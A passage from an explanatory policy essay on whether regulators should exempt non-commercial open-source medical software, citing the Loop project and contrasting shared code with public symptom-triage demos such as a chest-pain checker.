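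Finally, regulators could leave non-commercial sharing alone, as the EU's commercial condition largely does already. Loop is the strongest evidence for this approach. Volunteers wrote and improved the code in public for years before Tidepool turned it into an authorised product. Stricter rules at the start might have stopped the project before anyone had evidence to submit. Downey and colleagues argue that the complexity of getting approval in several jurisdictions could discourage open-source developers from seeking it in future. The Johner Institute lists other benefits that developers claim, including public scrutiny of errors and availability to people who cannot pay.

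Those benefits come mostly from sharing code, models and test results. A student can keep nearly all of them while limiting the live demo to sample cases, and researchers can still copy and improve the code. The argument for leaving people alone is much weaker for a page that tells strangers whether their chest pain can wait, because visitors can't usefully inspect the code and bear the risk themselves.
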